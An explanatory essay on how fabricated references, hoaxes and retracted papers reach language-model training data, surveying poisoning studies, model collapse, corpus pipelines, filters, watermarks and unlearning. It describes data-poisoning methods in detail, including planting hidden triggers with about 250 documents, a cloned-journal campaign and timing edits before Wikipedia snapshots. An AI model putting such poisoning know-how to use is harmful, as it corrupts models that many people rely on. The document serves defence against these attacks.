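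Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the trained model still represented the facts as false. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact and rarely when the trained model did. In a further stage of training, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and acknowledge that this may have changed its output without changing its beliefs.

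The older method, which trains a model on one false fact at a time, had a side effect. Models trained this way lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones when tested on examples such as Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite. For registries, that could be a bigger problem than any one false fact, because such a model might accept invented cases in general. But each of these small models was trained on 10,000 documents about its false fact, far more than a typical fake gets on the web.

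### Small doses in ordinary training

Two studies from 2025 tested different things, but both mixed bad documents into ordinary training from the start, which is closer to what happens when a developer collects text from the web.

Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University replaced 0.001% of a 100-billion-token training corpus with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that a language model had written for about $5. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful medical content than one trained on the unaltered corpus. It did just as well on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would not have noticed the difference.

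Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied *hidden triggers*, which make a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Their trigger made the model produce gibberish. Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to plant it in models of all four sizes they tested, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably.

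| Study | What the researchers planted | Amount | Effect | What it tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slocum and colleagues | One false fact, after ordinary training | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | The model used and defended the fact | Belief |
| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation, during ordinary training | 2,000 articles, 0.001% of the corpus | 4.8% more harmful content | Belief, measured by the model's answers |
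| Souly and colleagues | A phrase followed by gibberish, during ordinary training | 250 documents, 0.00016% of the largest corpus | Gibberish whenever the phrase appeared | Hidden trigger |

The trigger phrase in the last row had no other meaning in the corpus, so adding clean text did nothing to counteract it. A false claim about vaccines competes with many accurate documents, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The last row therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model believe anything. The number of false documents needed for a belief probably grows with the corpus, though Alber and colleagues' results don't settle this.

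A fabricated reference falls somewhere between the two. Its title is unique, like a trigger phrase, so no accurate document contradicts it directly. A few hundred copies might be enough for a model to recite it, but no published experiment seems to have tested this with references.

### Model collapse

People often discuss false records together with *model collapse*, the idea that models get worse when they train on text written by other models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known version in *Nature* in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a passage that started with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

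Rare things disappear first. Suppose that a corpus mentions an obscure judgment once, and that a perfect model writes a new corpus of the same size in which everything appears, on average, as often as before. There is about a 37% chance (1/e) that the new corpus won't mention the judgment at all. Once the judgment is gone, no later model can bring it back. After nine generations, about 83% of such judgments would have disappeared.

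This depends on each generation throwing away the original text, which developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024, in response to an earlier version of the claim, that real developers keep their old data and add to it. In the example, the judgment would then never disappear, because the original mention stays in the corpus. They also worked out the effect in a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, each generation adds less:

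total error = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. Their experiments with models of text, images and molecules gave similar results. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data at each step left only minor degradation.

Some later work is less reassuring. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that in some simplified settings, even a small fixed share of synthetic data, 1% or less, can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. They also call this collapse, but it is much milder than the jackrabbits. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues looked at developers who keep all their data but can train on only a sample of it, and found a gradual decline instead of a breakdown. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research and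 argued that the catastrophic kinds are unlikely in practice. Models have since kept improving while AI-written text has spread across the web and developers have deliberately trained on a great deal of it, which supports that argument.

False records remain a problem even if collapse never happens. Collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy across everything a model writes, and it can happen even when every sentence in the corpus is true. A false record makes a model wrong about one thing, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Sutradhar and Roger's main training set had nearly 500,000 AI-written documents, almost all about false facts, yet the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed about the same. Mixing in genuine text prevents collapse, but it corrects a false record only if some of that text covers the same subject.

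Both problems affect obscure records, which are the first to disappear when models train on one another's output and the easiest to imitate because few documents mention them.

### How much of a training corpus could be fabricated references

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. At about 50 tokens each, these would total roughly 7.3 million tokens, or about one part in two million (0.00005%) of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The vaccine misinformation that Alber and colleagues tested made up a share 20 times larger.

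The estimate covers only four archives and is a lower bound even for those, so the true share could well be several times higher. Fake citations in court filings would add little, since Charlotin's database has only a few thousand cases.

Most of these references also differ from one another. The 7.3 million tokens are somewhat more than Slocum and colleagues needed to teach a model one plausible falsehood, but the documents they used all supported the same claim. A typical fabricated reference appears in only one paper, far fewer than 250 or 2,000, so a model is unlikely to learn it.

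Fabricated references in training data can't explain much of today's hallucination, and models were already inventing references in 2023, before many fakes had reached the archives. For now, ordinary fakes do most of their damage through retrieval, where one copy is enough to change an answer.

The fakes that appear many times in a corpus are mostly famous ones, such as *Varghese* and bixonimania, and most documents that mention them also explain that they are fake. The experiments with false facts used documents that consistently supported the falsehood, so they don't show what a model learns when some documents repeat a hoax and others expose it.

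A deliberate campaign would be different, because its author could make every document repeat the same claim. Abalkina's list has more than 400 cloned journals. If each published five articles supporting the same invented finding, that would make more than 2,000 documents, and Alber and colleagues used 2,000.

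## Keeping fabricated records out of training data

A campaign of 2,000 false articles can affect what a model learns only if a developer trains on them. Developers already discard much of the text they collect, so they could discard forgeries too. But the software that turns records into training text also removes most of the evidence that distinguishes a genuine record from a fake.

### From the registry to the corpus

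Suppose a journal publishes a paper as a signed PDF with a DOI and retracts it two years later. The paper goes through collection, text extraction, deduplication, quality filtering and mixing on its way into a training corpus.

Developers collect papers by downloading a registry's bulk export or crawling the web. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, took its arXiv papers from arXiv's bulk files. A crawler may instead find a copy on an author's home page that nobody updated after the paper was retracted.

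Software then extracts plain text from the file. The text lacks the PDF's signature and any "RETRACTED" stamp that the publisher added as an image, and its hash won't match the signed file's. It often lacks the publication date too. *CORTEX* (2026) compares five ways of building a corpus from web pages, and only its own method extracts metadata such as dates. One popular extraction tool doesn't reliably find dates, and the tool that CORTEX added to find them is about eight times slower. Many developers also clean the text. The pipeline in *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), a project to train a language model on climate research, deletes web addresses. Journals now usually print DOIs as web addresses, so those would be deleted too.

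Deduplication can remove a paper's retraction notice. The original paper and the version with "RETRACTED" in its title are almost identical, so software that removes near-copies keeps only one, which may be the unmarked one. Software that removes only exact copies keeps both, and the model trains on the withdrawn findings twice. But deduplication helps against forgeries, because it reduces a fake article copied word for word by 400 cloned sites to a single document. This matters because Slocum and colleagues could teach a model plausible false facts by repeating a smaller set of documents.

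Quality filters remove text that is short, garbled or in the wrong language. Filtering and deduplication removed about half of the 20 million English articles in *SciLaD* (2025), a scientific corpus. These filters rarely test whether a document is true, so a fluent forgery passes. They can also remove corrections. The climate pipeline drops any document under 200 tokens, so it can easily drop a retraction notice and keep the retracted paper.

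Finally, the developer decides how often each source appears in the training data. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of its crawled web text. A good registry should be repeated in the same way as Wikipedia, but any forgeries in it will be repeated too.

A developer can avoid most of these losses by checking the original files before extraction and then writing the result into the text. A first line with the bare DOI and the words "retracted on 30 March 2026" would remain through the later steps, because the software treats it as ordinary prose.

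### What each filter misses

Taking records only from a registry's own export keeps out cloned journals and altered copies. *MixtureVitae* (2025) started from something similar, a list of approved government and international websites, though its aim was to avoid copyright trouble. It then added pages from other sites that declared an open licence, which a cloned journal can do as easily as a real one. But an export contains whatever the registry let in, including papers with fake references, and it preserves mistakes that the registry later fixed. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that somebody who knows when Wikipedia makes its regular bulk copy can insert a false claim just beforehand, and the copy will keep it even if editors undo the change within minutes.

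A *manifest* lists every file in an export with its hash, so a developer can detect any file that has changed since the registry made the list. Some image collections consist only of web addresses, and Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have taken control of 0.01% of one collection for $60 by buying expired domain names. A manifest would expose any images swapped this way. The registry should also put the manifest's own hash in a public log, so that an intruder can't quietly replace both the files and the manifest. But a manifest can't identify a document that was false when the registry received it.

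To remove withdrawn papers, a developer can compare their DOIs with the free Retraction Watch data. This misses copies that have lost their DOI and papers that journals retract after the training run. A developer can't rely on a model to identify retracted papers instead. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three openly available models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, without web access. The models classified the article as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases, and the reasons they gave for correct answers were often wrong. False retraction claims were rare, with 55 in a test on 34,070 sound articles. The best policy seems to be to remove the paper but keep the retraction notice, so that the model may learn that the journal withdrew it.

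Looking up every citation inside a document catches fabricated references, but the false alarms add up. The arXiv papers that Zhao and colleagues studied have about 30 references each. Suppose the software fails to match 1.1% of genuine references, the rate after cleaning in the earlier example of a journal, and that these errors fall at random:

share of sound papers with at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.989^30 = 28%

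Without the cleaning, the error rate is 4.5% and the share rises to 75%. Even with careful software, a developer who discarded every paper with an unmatched reference would lose more than a quarter of the good ones.

Text archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains very few chatbot fabrications. Developers have to go by the capture date, because a forger can put any date on a page. The Common Pile's largest set of scientific papers runs to October 2024, so a developer would have to remove the later papers. Old snapshots still contain earlier frauds, such as the invented crystal structures of 2010, and they lack all later judgments and papers. They also lack recent retractions of the papers they hold, so developers should pair them with a current list of retractions.

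A machine-written style is much weaker evidence of fabrication. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports the share of papers in the Scopus index whose titles or abstracts contained any of 12 words that chatbots use unusually often. In 2024 the share was 15.8% for retracted papers and 8.1% for other published papers. A filter based on those words would catch 262 retracted papers and throw out 245,741 others, more than 900 for each one caught. Some of those others may yet be retracted, but many authors use language models legitimately to translate their work. Better detectors exist, but they too would discard accurate text that a model wrote.

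### A filter applied to a million papers

Suppose a developer has a million biomedical papers and one in 277 contains a fabricated reference, the rate the *Lancet* audit found for early 2026. A filter removes 95% of the affected papers and mistakenly removes 2% of the others.

| | At the start | Removed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with a fabrication | 3,610 | 3,430 | 180 |
| Papers without one | 996,390 | 19,928 | 976,462 |
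| All papers | 1,000,000 | 23,358 | 976,642 |

The share of papers containing a fabrication falls from one in 277 to about one in 5,400. But only one in seven of the removed papers had a fabrication, so the developer discards nearly six sound papers for each fabricated one it removes.

A 2% loss would fall unevenly, because false alarms cluster on works that the indexes cover badly. If half of the false alarms fall on the 5% of papers that cite mostly such works, that group loses a fifth of its papers while the rest lose about 1%. The model would then learn less about subjects that already have few genuine documents to outweigh a fake.

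Most affected papers have only one or two fake references, so it would be better to delete those and keep the paper. A false alarm would then remove about 50 tokens of genuine text, instead of the roughly 6,000 in an average SciLaD article. If each of the 19,928 sound papers had one reference wrongly flagged, the developer would lose a million tokens instead of 120 million. The developer should still remove any paper whose references are mostly fake.

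### Marks on AI-generated text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026, the later deadline set by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

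A voluntary code of practice supplies the details, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, so people don't have to try each company's detector in turn.

Plain text can't carry a signed statement about its origin the way an image file can, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes one such method, which Google DeepMind developed. A model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the previous few words. Anyone with the key can later test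 whether the word choices match it.

A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key gives every possible next token a score between 0 and 1, and the scores of the tokens that the model picks average 0.6. In unmarked text they average 0.5, with some variation:

typical chance variation in the average = 0.29 / √(number of tokens)

For 200 tokens, the standard deviation is about 0.02, and chance would produce an average of 0.6 or higher about once in two million passages. For 50 tokens, the length of a typical reference, it is about 0.04, and chance would produce such an average about once in 140 passages. A developer who tested a million genuine references this way would get about 7,000 false alarms.

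A watermark survives text extraction because it is in the words themselves, so a developer can check for it at any stage. But rewriting the text removes it, factual passages carry less of it because fewer word choices are possible, and most text from 2023 to 2025 has none. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can also turn the watermark off.

A mark identifying text as AI-generated doesn't show that the text is false. A scientist who asks Claude to translate a sound paper gets back marked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text without a detectable mark may still come from an AI. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output, so a rival developer that wants to clean its training data may not qualify.

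### Teaching a model which sources to trust

A developer can label every document with its source and let the model learn which labels are reliable, instead of deleting doubtful records. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They gave famous people random aliases and trained the model on statements that linked an alias to a person, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't.

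In a second round, the model trained on true statements about new people, each marked with one of the two tags, and no questions. It then answered questions more accurately about people whose statements carried the first tag than about the others. Only the tags could have caused the difference, so the model had learned to absorb more from the source that had been accurate in the first round.

The effect was small but held up over 20 runs. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the statement, and only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one test, a third tag that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one, and the team couldn't explain why. Slocum and colleagues found no such effect, possibly because their documents gave the model no evidence that well-known institutions were more often right.

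*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured a much larger effect on a different problem, in which useless text crowds out useful facts. Small models trained on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text was useful biographies, of people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was useless because it described so many people that the models could learn almost nothing about any of them. The useless text cut the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of up to 20. When each useful biography started with a special marker, the loss shrank to a factor of two, even though nobody told the models what the marker meant, and with 300 appearances per person it disappeared. But the useless biographies didn't contradict the useful ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models treat false claims.

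Web addresses can serve as labels in ordinary training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left addresses out so that the finished model could work without them. This improved models of four sizes, and further tests suggested that addresses help mainly by showing which documents come from the same place. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Quality-score and topic labels made no noticeable difference. A registry's name may therefore be a more useful label than a developer's own reliability grade, and pipelines that delete web addresses remove that label.

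Labels can make a model worse at working out the context from a few words. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to show this effect, so labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. Questions about a case or a paper are usually short, so labels may not help with them.

Developers can also label bad text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning marker throughout unsafe passages, then steering the finished model away from wording likely to lead to the marker. The same technique might work for retracted papers, but none of these experiments used fabricated judgments or papers.

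### After training

If a registry withdraws a record after a model has trained on it, deleting the record from the corpus does not change the model. Training slightly adjusts billions of parameters for each batch of text, and later batches adjust the same ones again, so no part of the model holds only that record.

Retraining a model without a fabricated record removes the record's influence completely but takes as much computation as the original training. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the corpus into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one of them, but models trained on small parts are usually weaker. In practice, a correction takes effect when the developer next trains a model from scratch, which can be later than the next release because companies often build several releases on one trained model.

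Editing changes the parameters behind a single statement. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, an edit often changed one consequence of a fact but not the others. After an edit, a chatbot might deny that bixonimania exists but still list blue light as a cause of dark eyelids. Training on documents that state the truth should correct more of these related claims, since the same method planted false facts so well. Generating 40,000 documents for one fact cost Slocum's team between $16 and $80, depending on the model that wrote them. That is affordable for correcting a famous hoax, but a typical fake reference doesn't need it.

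Methods for removing information from a trained model may only hide it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several such methods and then retrained the models on some of the facts they were meant to remove. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts.

A developer also has to trace a false answer to its source. *DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model to identify the dataset behind its output. The method uses one tag per dataset because tagging every document would take too much computation, so the model could identify a bad collection but not the bad paper in it.

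Retrieval gives a model the current record without changing the model, and Thelwall's results suggest that models need this record to recognise retractions. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when documents in a prompt conflict, models tend to follow the more credible source. They do much worse when only a bad source is available. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing better. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy text nearly every time. Newer models may do better, but an invented case leaves them with only untrustworthy sources. An assistant should therefore query the registry before the open web and tell the user if the registry has no such case.

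### Who should act

Registries are in the best position to protect the labels, because one registry's work serves every developer. A registry could publish a plain-text version of each record, with the identifier and status in the first line, and a signed manifest of hashes for the whole set. Developers would then not need to extract text from signed PDFs. Parts of this already exist. The U.S. Government Publishing Office publishes hashes of its files, arXiv offers bulk downloads, and Crossref provides the Retraction Watch data for free. Courts have no comparable list of withdrawn or corrected judgments.

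Only developers can use these signals, and only they know whether they do. Open projects publish the most. SciLaD shares its processing steps, and Climate-ModernBERT gives totals for each source but doesn't release the text. Since August 2025, EU law has required companies that release a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, including the websites that supplied the most text. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) notes that companies that sign a separate EU code also commit to publishing which web crawlers they use. A registry couldn't learn from either disclosure whether a company had checked a hash or dropped a retracted paper.

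Registries publish terms for bulk use but seldom seem to say who has taken a copy, or when. A registry that kept a list of its bulk users could notify them of each record it withdrew.

Outsiders can already test part of this without anyone's cooperation. Thelwall did so with only a list of retracted articles and a model with no web access. Developers could run the same test before each release and publish the score.
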